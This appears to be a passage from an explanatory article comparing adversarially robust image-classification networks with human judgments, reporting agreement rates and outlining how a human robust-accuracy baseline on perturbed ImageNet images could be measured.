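Networks that the search had not targeted provide a better estimate of how often networks agree with people in general. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 more networks from RobustBench on all 1,008 images. On average, these networks matched an individual person's choice 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% for another person. Guessing would match 50% of the time, so the networks' advantage over chance was a little more than half of people's.

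Even this gap may be larger than it would be on ordinary pictures. Some of the 17 networks have the same kind of architecture as the targeted ones and may share their weaknesses. The search was for pictures that confuse robust networks, not for ones that confuse people. The 67.3% therefore shows that robust networks and people disagree on some pictures that people classify consistently, but it doesn't measure how often such pictures occur.

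Among the 17 networks, accuracy under PGD attacks showed no clear relationship with human agreement, though 17 is too few to rule out a moderate one. The lack of a strong relationship is understandable because adversarial training constrains a network's outputs only near its training photographs, and the generated pictures may not be near any of them.

### What would count as a human baseline?

Human robust accuracy would be the share of images that a person still classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Nobody can measure this directly, because an attacker cannot compute how each pixel affects a person's answer. Experimenters can only show people perturbations made with networks, so the measured score would be an upper bound on human robust accuracy. This bound would probably be looser than the one AutoAttack gives for a network whose weights are available.

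A useful test would apply perturbations within 4/255 to ImageNet images. The perturbations should come from several robust networks, since those from ordinary networks hardly affect people. An image should count as a failure if any version changes the answer. Different people would have to judge the different versions, because someone who has already seen the photograph could remember the answer. Participants would also need to know the 1,000 classes, have enough time and classify the unaltered images for comparison. Networks should also be tested on perturbations made with other networks, as in the comparison by Gaziv and colleagues.

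The scoring would have to separate a person's mistake from a change in what the picture shows. If one person out of ten answers differently after an attack, that person probably made a mistake. If nine do, the original label is probably no longer right, and the image should not count against people or networks.

None of the experiments described here meets these conditions. The closest test of human accuracy on attacked ImageNet photographs comes from Zimmerli and colleagues, who covered pictures from ten easily distinguished classes with coloured geometric masks. Six people with no time limit averaged more than 93% accuracy at every difficulty level. But each level had only 25 pictures, and the masks were plainly visible patterns rather than changes limited to 4/255.
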